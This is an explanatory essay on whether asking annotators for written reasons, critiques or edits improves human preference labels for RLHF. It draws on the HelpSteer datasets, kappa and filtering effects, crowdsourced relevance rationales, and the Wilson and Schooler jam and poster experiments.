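# Do Written Critiques and Suggested Improvements Make Human Preference Annotations Better?

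## What is a preference annotation, and what makes one good?

A preference annotation is a person's recorded judgement of which of two answers is better, or of how good a single answer is on a scale. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these judgements to teach a model which answers people want. They buy them in bulk. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta disclosed more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 model. The judgements are noisy, and two people looking at the same pair often choose differently. Some projects also ask for text, such as a reason for the choice, a list of faults, a suggested improvement or a rewritten answer. Whether that text makes the judgement better depends on who or what uses it, and on what "better" means.

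A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but it will reproduce harmful or useless text as readily as good text. The usual correction is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, annotators compare the model's outputs. Second, where several annotators judged the same outputs, the developers combine their judgments. Third, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same annotated pairs.

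People collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. However, a comparison shows only that the annotator preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong.

### How annotators judged HelpSteer2-Preference

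Most developers don't publish their annotation methods. According to Lambert, the largest recent public sets of human preferences come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these sets, which is a useful example because it also includes a written justification for each judgement.

The annotator sees a prompt and two answers, and first rates each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator then marks one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. If both answers are too bad for a preference to be meaningful, the annotator can choose "neither response is valid" instead. Wang and colleagues left out a tie because they wanted annotators to commit to a choice and look harder at small differences. Finally, the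 annotator writes a justification for the choice. Scale AI, which managed the workforce, gave each pair to three to five annotators working independently.

Under the guidelines, annotators should compare answers first on how well they follow the prompt's instructions, then on factual correctness, then formatting, then clarity. If two answers tie on everything else, the annotator should choose the shorter one. One example prompt is a request for a list of four actions that increase oxygen, marked with lower-case letters starting from D. One answer complies, while the other uses capital letters and recommends respiration and exercise, both of which consume oxygen. The model justification rates the first answer "much better" and cites the second answer's capital letters and scientific errors.

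The guidelines gave annotators little instruction on how to write a justification, and the justifications reflect this. They average four sentences, or roughly 100 words, and only about half contain the word "because". In about 7.6 percent, the annotator never states which answer is better, and in a few of those the annotator declares a tie, which the scale did not allow.

### From judgements to a reward model

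A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. In practice it is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its reading of the whole text into a score. To train it, developers borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers one item over another depends only on the difference between the two items' scores. The training procedure adjusts the reward model so as to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

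$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the answer the annotator chose, *y_r* the one they rejected and *r* the score. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, and the correction is larger the further the chosen answer falls below it.

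That last property makes bad labels more harmful. If the reward model already scores the better response in a pair 2 points higher, a correct label barely changes the model, but a wrong label pushes it in the opposite direction about seven times as hard.

The formula's scores mean nothing on their own, since adding 10 to both changes nothing. A person may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of one number per answer can express. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, lists this among several ways people's preferences fail to fit the model. The plain loss doesn't account for how strong the preference was, though Wang and colleagues also tried a version that multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the annotator's grade. The formula doesn't include the justification either, so in ordinary reward-model training,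 text can matter only by changing which answer the annotator picks or which labels are kept in the training set.

### Four kinds of text, four routes

The oxygen list can illustrate the terms. A *rationale* is the annotator's reason for their own judgement: "I chose the first because the second ignores the lower-case instruction." A *critique* points out the faults or merits of an answer, whether a person or a model wrote it, and need not come with a choice: "Item E is wrong, since respiration uses up oxygen." A *refinement suggestion* states a change that would improve the answer, such as replacing respiration with planting trees. An *edit* is a rewritten version of the list. Real annotations often mix these. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators write 50 to 250 words of feedback on each answer, which could include both critique and suggestions. A separate group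 then edited the answer based on that feedback.

Most simply, such text could help the annotator who writes it. Having to give a reason may make them read more closely, notice the capital letters and choose differently, even if nobody else reads what they wrote. The text could also help a second annotator or a reviewer, who may spot an error in the reason or learn something they had missed, and then change the label. An AI system can also write the critique and show it to a person before they judge, which might reveal faults they would have overlooked or convince them of faults that do not exist. Finally, developers can leave the labels alone and train a model on the text, as Wang and colleagues did with their justifications.

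Collecting written reasons can easily bring one benefit without another, though people who argue for it tend to treat the benefits as one. Writing a reason may sharpen an annotator's attention yet produce text that is useless for training, and a critique that misleads a tired annotator may be excellent training material once someone has checked it. Evidence for one benefit is therefore weak evidence for the others. Wang and colleagues collected justifications to make their data easier to interpret, and did not claim that writing them improved anyone's choice.

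### Agreement, and why it is not enough

The easiest way to check a batch of annotations is to measure how often two annotators agree. On preference pairs, they usually agree 60 to 75 percent of the time, according to the studies that Quan (2024) cites in *DMoERM*.

Raw percentage agreement overstates how consistent annotators are, because two people choosing at random would agree on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs, each chooses answer A half the time, and they agree on 75. Chance alone would produce 50 agreements, so they have 25 of the 50 possible agreements above chance, and kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

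The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each annotator chooses A or B. If both choose A for 90 of the 100 pairs, they would agree on 82 by chance (81 times on A and once on B). Agreement on 86 pairs then looks high but gives a kappa of only 0.22.

With graded judgements, the size of a disagreement also matters. The quadratic-weighted form weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so on a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. The HelpSteer papers report this version.

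The 60 to 75 percent agreement range does not support Quan's inference that at least a quarter of preference labels are noise. If every pair had one right answer and annotators erred independently, 75 percent agreement would mean that each annotator was wrong about 15 percent of the time, and 60 percent agreement would mean about 28 percent. But annotators may well not err independently, and a shared bias would raise agreement without making the labels any better.

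Annotators can agree on wrong labels if they share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. If the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter in 40, two annotators who always choose the longer one will agree on every pair and get 40 wrong. Their kappa will still be 1, provided the longer answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. Real annotators are less extreme. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several collection pipelines in which people leaned towards the longer answer. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found a weak preference for longer answers when the gap in length was moderate and a weak preference for shorter ones when it was very large. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness rating was 0.08.

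Detecting a bias that annotators share requires knowing the right answer in advance. This is straightforward for arithmetic or questions of fact. For open-ended writing, researchers sometimes create a right answer by producing responses at set levels of quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) did this, and people picked the response from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time. But the higher-level response was nearly always longer too, so always picking the longer one would have scored 99.3 percent. The human judges clearly did not follow that rule, but its high score shows that the answer key can barely distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for length. In a follow-up, 12 annotators judged pairs with the lengths reversed. Even there, *JudgmentBench* does not claim to separate a bias towards length from real differences in quality, since a longer response may contain more useful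 analysis.

### Whose intent?

Many of the questions people ask chatbots have no answer key. The remaining standard for a label is agreement with intent, which means that it matches what someone would endorse on reflection. That person may be the annotator, whoever wrote the guidelines, or the user who typed the prompt, and the three can want different things.

A label is a poor record of a preference if the annotator would reverse it a week later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such reversals in PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people scored from 1 to 100. One annotator had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 136 of the 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points. Some of those differences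 may be fair, since the items were not exactly the same. Consistency is also not enough, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give similar scores each time while judging something other than what the guideline's author had in mind.

Whether that second problem counts as an error depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which most technical papers don't do. Annotators may serve as an *extension* of the designers, judging as the designers would if they had the time. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, and wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." It screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75 percent as a soft threshold. Annotators may instead supply *evidence*, either about facts (is this dosage right?)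 or about what a community thinks (would people find these lyrics offensive?). Anthropic leaned this way in its early work, letting crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and not filtering them by agreement. Or annotators may hold *authority*, as a representative group whose verdict binds the developer because of who they are, for instance on whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy.

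The right measure of quality depends on this distinction. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, their labels should be checked against the designers' own, and a low kappa is a defect. If they report on facts, low agreement is again a warning, but an expert's answer should take precedence over the designers'. If they stand for a divided public, either as evidence of its views or as its representatives, Coyne argues that neither kappa nor the designers' labels should serve as a check, because disagreement is part of the result. Pressing such annotators towards consensus would raise agreement scores but make the data worse.

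Few instructions make clear which role applies. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but weren't told whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains the field's low annotator agreement, which is plausible but untested. The vagueness also makes it harder to tell whether written reasons improve labels, because asking annotators to justify their choices by the guidelines could bring labels closer to the guideline author's intent but further from what the annotators themselves would prefer.

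The user gets the least attention. More than 95 percent of the prompts in HelpSteer2 came from a site where people had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and annotators who hadn't written the prompts had to guess what each person wanted. Developers can ask users directly, and ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers to choose between. But a choice made on the spot differs from one made on reflection, and people favor answers that flatter them or echo their beliefs. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers.

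### What filtering does to kappa

HelpSteer2-Preference has written justifications and, in its final form, a very high kappa. It would be easy to credit the one for the other.

Agreement between annotators on the raw preferences was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair, and dropped the tenth of pairs where even those three spanned more than two points. For instance, judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 become −1, 2 and 3, which still span four points, so the pair is dropped. This raised kappa to 0.843. Next they removed the 22 percent of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, which they took to show no clear preference. This left 7,118 pairs and raised kappa to 0.878.

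The justifications cannot explain the rise from 0.489 to 0.878. The annotators wrote them before the filtering began, so both figures are for judgements with justifications. The figure rose because the filtering kept only judgements that agreed with the others. No second group judged the same pairs without writing justifications, so there is no comparable figure for judgements made without them.

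Keeping only the most similar judgements can create agreement even when the judgements are random. If five annotators tossed a coin to choose between A and B for each pair, at least three would always match. Keeping the three most similar judgements would then give perfect agreement and a kappa of 1, with no information about the answers. HelpSteer2-Preference is nowhere near that bad, because its raw agreement was well above chance, many pairs had fewer than five judgements and the scale had six grades. There is also a decent case for the filtering, since the developers wanted clear training examples and outlying judgements are often careless. But the final kappa describes only the pairs that remained after filtering, so it doesn't measure how well the annotators judged.

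Agreement rose after filtering in other datasets too. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness ratings went from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three closest ratings. It reached 0.791 once they dropped the answers that annotators still disagreed about. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs, two students to a pair, without asking for written reasons. Weighted kappa was 0.43, and leaving out the roughly 13 percent of pairs with the widest disagreements raised it to 0.72. The difference between their 0.43 and the raw 0.489 of HelpSteer2-Preference may not be due to the justifications, because the annotators, pairs, scales and instructions also differed.

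The successor dataset reached 0.890 with justifications of only 10 to 50 words. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this figure to strict recruitment, quality control and similar filtering, and does not mention the justifications as a cause.

A fair test would give comparable pairs to two groups of annotators, ask only one group to explain its choices in writing, and compare the raw judgements before anyone discards any. Quan ran a similar test with scores instead of written explanations, splitting 200 pairs of creative texts at random into two sets. Three annotators judged one set directly. For the other set, annotators first scored each text on five points, including readability and logic, and then gave an overall preference. Annotators agreed more often on the overall preference when they scored the texts first. With about 100 pairs in each set, the result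 is suggestive at best, and scoring readability is a different task from explaining a choice in one's own words.

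## Does having to write a reason make an annotator's own judgement better?

The main evidence on this question comes from two experiments with conflicting results. In one, crowd workers rated web pages more accurately when they had to back up their ratings. In the other, students who had to explain why they liked various jams agreed less with expert tasters. Neither experiment involved answers from a language model, and nobody appears to have published a randomised comparison of preference labels with and without a free-text reason. The answer therefore depends largely on which of these two tasks a given preference annotation more closely resembles.

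### Rating web pages

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues collected more than 10,000 judgements for *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016) on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues published a longer analysis of the experiment in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020). Each worker saw a search query such as "dogs for adoption", a paragraph explaining what the searcher wanted, and a web page, then rated the page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant".

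The researchers compared three versions of the task. In the standard version, workers only gave a rating. In the rationale version, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support the rating. In the two-stage version, one worker supplied a rating and an excerpt, and four reviewers saw both before confirming or changing the rating. Five people judged each of 700 pages in each version, at five cents a judgement. The researchers didn't screen the workers or plant test questions. They used the official ratings from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, as the answer key, after merging some grades so that the scales matched.

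| Who judged each page | Correct on two grades | Correct on three grades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One worker, rating only | 65% | 47% |
| One worker, with excerpt | 80% | 64% |
| One worker and one reviewer | 85% | 75% |
| Five workers, rating only | 86% | 75% |
| Five workers, with excerpts | 92% | 84% |
| Five workers, with excerpts, after filtering | 96% | 91% |
| One worker and four reviewers | 96% | 91% |

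For the five-person rows, McDonnell and colleagues combined the ratings with a method that estimates each worker's reliability and gives reliable workers more weight.

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they computed the 80 percent figure, so merely having to supply one seems to have been enough to cause the rise from 65 percent. Agreement also rose, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) going from 0.61 to 0.79 on the two-grade question.

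The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. If five workers were each right 65 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right only about 76 percent of the time. Shared mistakes would normally lower that figure. Yet Kutlu and colleagues report 84 percent for a simple majority of five in the standard version, so the 65 percent looks too low. Neither paper mentions the mismatch. The majority verdicts are a safer basis for comparison. They were right 84 percent of the time without excerpts and 92 percent with them, which is still a large gain because it halves the errors.

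The answer key was also a problem. In a pilot on 70 pages, the workers agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, but not with the official ratings. The researchers studied those ratings closely but couldn't explain the disagreement, because the official assessors had left no reasons. They switched to a different TREC collection for the main study. A researcher who rated 200 pages from that collection without seeing the official grades matched them 95 percent of the time on the two-grade question.

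### Using the excerpts

The two-stage version tested whether an excerpt helps the person reviewing a rating. Reviewers read that "Alice" had typed the query and that "Tom" had rated the page and chosen an excerpt from it. They then said whether they agreed with Tom and explained why in their own words. In one case, Tom rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but his excerpt was about rescue dogs that needed a home. The reviewer changed the rating to "definitely relevant". In another, Tom gave a dog rescue site the highest rating, and the reviewer lowered it by one grade because the site was Australian and Alice probably lived in the United States.

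The first workers were right on 78 percent of pages. Reviewers corrected 18 of every 22 errors and introduced no new ones. One worker and one reviewer together did about as well as five workers in the standard version. The four reviewers also agreed with each other very often (a kappa of 0.85), but this is less impressive because they had all seen the same rating from Tom. Copying Tom can't explain their accuracy, because he was wrong more than a fifth of the time. We can't tell from this design how much they were helped by Tom's excerpt and how much by having to write an explanation themselves. The next section covers annotators who argue with each other instead of reviewing in sequence.

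The researchers also used the excerpts to decide which ratings to keep. They reasoned that accurate workers would tend to copy the same passages. For each page, software scored the similarity of every pair of excerpts from 0 to 1. It then rounded the highest score down to the nearest tenth and kept only ratings whose excerpt scored at least that high with another excerpt. If the two closest excerpts scored 0.67, the cut-off was 0.6. This filtering raised the accuracy of five workers' verdicts from 92 to 96 percent.

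This filter is more defensible than the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, which selected labels by their agreement. Here the researchers filtered on the reasons and checked the labels against an outside answer key, so the filtering did not guarantee an improvement. But Kutlu and colleagues report that accuracy fell when some of them tried the same filters in a 2018 study, and they don't know why. The method would also have to be redesigned for free text, where two people can give the same reason without sharing a phrase.

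### Why an unread excerpt might help

McDonnell and colleagues propose two reasons why requiring a supporting passage might improve ratings. First, a worker who has to find a passage must read the page and think about it. Second, the requirement discourages cheating. A worker paid by the task can click a random rating in a second, but finding a passage that seems to support that rating takes about as long as doing the job properly. Workers may also expect someone to check. The researchers could test these ideas only indirectly, by looking at whether the ratings improved.

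Requiring rationales may have raised accuracy by driving away careless workers, without improving anyone's judgement. People on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, and the rationale version paid the same for what looked like more work. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have avoided or abandoned the task. They checked whether more experienced people had taken it on, using the 43 percent of the data that remained after a later loss. People who had completed at least 20 tasks did roughly three-quarters of the work in both versions. They were right 63 percent of the time without excerpts and 78.5 percent with them, and less experienced people improved almost as much. But experienced people can be careless too, so this doesn't rule out that careless workers went elsewhere.

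Giving more weight to reliable workers raised the accuracy of the standard version from 84 to 86 percent but did not improve the rationale version, which also suggests that the rationale version had less careless work in it. A developer who buys labels on an open marketplace gets better labels whether the careless workers left or became more careful. A developer with a fixed team of vetted annotators should expect a smaller gain, because their work is less careless to begin with.

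Preference annotators could read more carefully. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 prompts and answer pairs, so that annotators had to uncover the words with a mouse, and recorded where the mouse went. Annotators often skipped the later parts of answers. They re-read something in 54 percent of cases, and agreement between annotators was higher when they re-read an answer.

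Asking annotators for a reason could plausibly make them re-read the text. De Langis and colleagues observed re-reading but did not assign anyone to do it, so their study does not establish whether it improves judgement. Longer reading times went with lower agreement, perhaps because annotators spend longer on pairs they find hard. Annotators returned to the answer they went on to choose in 38.4 percent of cases and to the rejected one in 25.4 percent. Someone who re-reads an answer to find support for it is unlikely to discover that the other one was better.

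### Excerpts are not explanations

Preference projects that collect reasons usually want them in the annotator's own words. McDonnell and colleagues instead asked workers to copy a passage from the page, because software can check whether the passage appears there and because an earlier experiment had found that workers who had to write comments often produced unhelpful text that was hard to filter out.

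The little evidence on free text is less encouraging. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Chang and colleagues in which crowd workers labelled images and justified their labels in their own words. The justifications alone did not make the labels more accurate. That study differed from the web-page research in its task as well as in asking for explanations instead of excerpts, so either difference could explain the result. Still, the improvement on web pages isn't evidence that every kind of written reason helps.

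An excerpt can show that a page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant, since the relevant part might be somewhere else. Workers who rejected a page often copied whatever summed up its content. One, judging a page that should have been the home of a radio programme, pasted an advertisement for Adobe's Flash Player. Others wrote "N/A". Annotators would also have no passage to copy when the main fault of a chatbot's answer is an omission, such as a dangerous interaction left out of an answer about a medicine.

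### When a chatbot can write the reason

The argument that requiring reasons deters cheating depends on a fake reason taking as much work as a real one. That was a reasonable assumption in 2016, but an annotator can now paste a prompt and two answers into a chatbot and get a choice with a fluent justification within seconds. Requiring supporting excerpts offers little protection, since a model can pick those out too.

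Some crowd workers use language models for written tasks. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed machine-written responses. The share who received them is probably higher, because researchers with more than five years of experience were more likely to have noticed any. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 percent of crowd workers rely on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34 percent of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Nine of the surveyed researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

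These figures cover all kinds of free text, and reasons for preferences may differ. But the task is very similar, since a paid stranger writes a short piece of prose that few people will read closely. Researchers try to discourage machine-written text with warnings or by disabling copy and paste, which reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection is not yet feasible.

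Asking for a written reason could even make the labels worse. Once an annotator has read both answers, choosing one takes a single click, but writing 100 words about the choice takes enough work to give them a motive to use a chatbot. An annotator who has pasted both answers into a chatbot to get the text could easily accept its choice as well. No study seems to have measured how often this happens in preference annotation, but a developer could look for it by checking whether labels shift towards a popular model's choices after the text box is added.

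The overlap filter would also become less reliable, because two workers who consult the same model may give matching reasons for the same wrong label, and the filter would keep both. Among the researchers who had noticed machine-written responses, almost a third had seen suspiciously similar text from different workers.

Taking care can still help annotators who write their own reasons, but a person's convincing reason shows little about how they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify the choice on a separate page. On a fifth of the trials, the second page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants did not object to 91 percent of these swaps. One participant had preferred an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus, but praised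 the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate" when it was presented as their choice.

Some of these people may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Wu found some sign of awareness in 40 percent of participants, and some justifications matched the answer the person had originally picked. But the justifications people wrote after missing a swap were no shorter than genuine ones and took no less time to write, so a developer could not have used length or speed to tell them apart.

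Wu's participants wrote their reasons after choosing and without the two answers side by side. Writing a reason at that stage can only justify the choice, unless the annotator can still change it. HelpSteer2-Preference also had annotators write the justification last. A developer who wants the writing to improve the choice should ask for the reason first, or at least keep both answers on the screen and let annotators change their choice.

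### Jam, courses and posters

Asking annotators to give reasons before they judge risks making their judgement worse, as it did for participants in the experiments in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991).

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes the first experiment, in which 49 college students each tasted five brands of strawberry jam that ranged in quality according to trained experts. Half the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. Everyone then rated the jams. For students who had written about their major, the correlation between their ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. For those who had written about the jams, it was 0.11.

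In the second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, others evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. The control group's choices matched expert opinion better than those of either other group. According to *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (2009), the control group was also more likely to remember the important information about the courses than the students who had analysed their reasons.

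Wilson and Schooler offer a separate explanation for each group. They argue that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, because people often can't say exactly why they like something and settle on whatever is easy to put into words. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), a later paper from the same research group, gives the example of someone who likes a Monet. Asked why, the viewer may find it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject, and may then start to like the painting less. Evaluating every attribute, according to Wilson and Schooler, makes people's judgements more moderate, so that good and bad options end up looking alike.

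Wilson and colleagues concede that experts have no authority over which jam a student likes, and their poster experiment answers this objection better than the jam study could. They asked 43 female students to rate five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon and two photographs of cats with captions. About half first wrote down what they liked and disliked about each one. An experimenter then threw these notes in a bin, and each student chose a poster to take home while nobody was watching. In the control group, 20 of 21 chose one of the paintings, compared with 14 of 22 among those who had given reasons.

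About three and a half weeks later, another experimenter telephoned the students. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, judging by whether they had kept them, hung them up and still liked them. This measures each choice against the student's own later opinion, which is close to checking whether a label matches the annotator's intent. If the effect carries over to annotation, asking people to explain a matter of taste could produce labels they would reject within a month. One experiment with 43 people doesn't establish that, but this kind of follow-up is the right test, and preference datasets rarely include one.

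The jam study has problems that the poster study doesn't fix. The MIT Press Reader points out that most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may not have remembered each one clearly. In an early version, some participants gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings matched the experts' better, but only five people did this. Participants may also have adjusted their ratings to match their written reasons because they thought the experimenters wanted consistency.

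The jam experiment seems to have no published direct replication, and Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making." Psychologists have tested a related and bolder claim, that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted than when they think them over. Many could not reproduce the effect, and an experiment with almost 400 participants found no advantage for distraction. These failures don't refute Wilson and Schooler, because they concern distraction rather than giving reasons, but they are a reason to be cautious about small, surprising experiments in this literature.

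People who know a subject well may be less affected by having to give reasons. Wilson and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment of theirs in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. The knowledgeable group gave reasons that fitted what they already thought. Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) concludes more generally that experts' intuitions and explicit reasoning agree. This is evidence that experts' judgements are stable, but not that they are right, because an expert with a firm but mistaken view would also keep it after giving reasons.

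### Do the two results conflict?

Writing a reason often seems to help when the evidence is on the page and hurt when the question is one of taste. Someone who has to quote a web page is looking at the text that determines whether the page is relevant. Someone who has to explain why they like a jam may not know the real causes, and will tend to report ones that are easy to name.

But the experiments also differed in other ways. Crowd workers had a financial motive to rush, and having to give a reason made that harder. The students had no such motive, so there was probably less carelessness to correct. The crowd workers also had grounds to think someone would check their excerpts, whereas Wilson and colleagues told students in the poster study they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons. And the crowd workers copied text, while the students wrote their own. Nobody has varied these factors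 one at a time, so the contrast between evidence and taste is only the most plausible explanation.

The course experiment doesn't fit that explanation neatly. Students had information about the courses, but they still chose worse by the experts' standard after analysing it, evidently because they weighed it badly. Asking for reasons should be safest when one or two visible facts settle the matter, as when the searcher wants a dog and the page is about pigs. It is riskier when the annotator has to balance many considerations, even if all of them are on the page.

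The two results are compatible because having to write a reason can make an annotator read more and also change what they count as important. The first effect should matter more for hurried workers doing simple checks, and the second for attentive people making an overall judgement about something they can't easily describe.

### What this suggests for preference annotation

Some preference judgements are very close to rating a web page, such as whether an answer used lower-case letters as the prompt asked, or whether a summary contains a claim that is missing from the article. An annotator can point to a passage to support these judgements, and having to do so should expose a careless choice. Judging the scientific error in the oxygen list is similar, but the annotator also has to know some biology.

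That last condition often fails. An annotator can copy the dosage from a medical answer, but copying it doesn't show whether it is correct. If the annotator doesn't know the correct dosage and doesn't look it up, reading more carefully won't help.

Judging poems, jokes and messages of condolence is more like judging jam, as is choosing the nicer of two friendly replies. Annotators who have to explain these choices may favour whatever is easiest to defend in writing. Explaining why an answer's tone is right takes much more skill than saying that it is longer or has clearer headings, so requiring a written reason for every choice could push labels towards length and formatting. This is a prediction from the jam and poster experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it on chatbot answers.

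Annotators' judgements about values may be the least stable. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often construct a preference on the spot, from cues in the context, and that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Asking for reasons may help an annotator who has no settled view to form one, or it may tie them to the first argument that comes to mind.

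A single comparison often mixes these kinds of judgement. One answer may follow the instructions better while the other is more pleasant to read. A developer could ask annotators for an excerpt to support any error they claim, but not ask them to explain their overall preference. This would discourage carelessness where asking for reasons is most likely to work, without making annotators justify their tastes.

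In the closest experiment on language-model answers, by Quan, annotators agreed more on an overall preference after scoring five qualities, such as readability and logic. They also agreed more on the separate qualities than other annotators did when they gave an overall preference directly. Quan took the idea from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

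This seems to be the opposite of the college course result, where evaluating every attribute made choices worse, but both findings could be true because Quan measured only agreement, while Wilson and Schooler compared choices with expert opinion. Giving all annotators the same checklist of five qualities should make their choices more alike, whether or not those qualities are what make a story good. That is an improvement if annotators are standing in for a developer who cares about those qualities, but it may not be if they are supposed to report which story they would rather read.

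Existing datasets can't easily fill the gap. When reasons are optional, few people give them, and those who do aren't a random sample. In the human study for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of stories on five qualities and then overall. They made 2,520 judgements in sets of six, but left only 112 written justifications. Comparing judgements with and without justifications would reveal little about the effect of writing one, because people may well write more when a choice is easy to explain or when they feel strongly about it.

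A randomised comparison should also vary the form and timing of the reason. Some annotators would copy an excerpt and others would write freely, some before choosing and some after. The comparison would need two measures of success, because accuracy can be measured only on questions with known answers. For matters of taste, the researchers could ask the same people again a few weeks later, as in the poster study.

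## Can written reasons tell a mistake from a real difference of opinion?

When two annotators disagree about a pair of answers, one of them may have made a mistake, such as misreading an answer or clicking on the wrong one. Or both may have judged carefully but want different things or understand the request differently. One of them may also have had no real preference and chosen only because the form required a choice. A developer should correct mistakes, keep real differences of opinion, and give little or no weight to choices with no preference behind them, but can't tell these cases apart from the labels alone.

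Written reasons can expose many mistakes and some differences in how people read a request. They are much worse at showing that an annotator had no preference, because people can write a sensible reason for almost any choice.

### A disagreement about a database

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from HelpSteer2 in which the prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a program that stores data and responds to typed commands. One answer speaks as the server and describes itself as robust and scalable. The other prints the symbol the server shows when waiting for a command, followed by "Now what?"

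Suppose Ana prefers the speech and Ben prefers the command line. Ana writes, "It stays in character, as the user asked." Ben writes, "The user wants to type commands and see what a server would return." Each reason fits both the prompt and the answer its writer chose. Ana and Ben have read the request differently, and the prompt doesn't show which reading is right. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the disagreement over this pair to an underspecified prompt. The developer should keep both labels, or ask the person who wrote the prompt which reading they meant.

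Suppose Ana had written, "I chose this one because the user can type commands into it." That describes the answer she rejected, so she probably clicked on the wrong one, and the developer should ask her to check. If she had written, "Both are fine, this one sounds a bit nicer," she may have no preference worth recording. That is harder to establish, because someone with a weak preference could write the same thing. The developer would have to show her the pair again some weeks later and see whether she chose the same answer.

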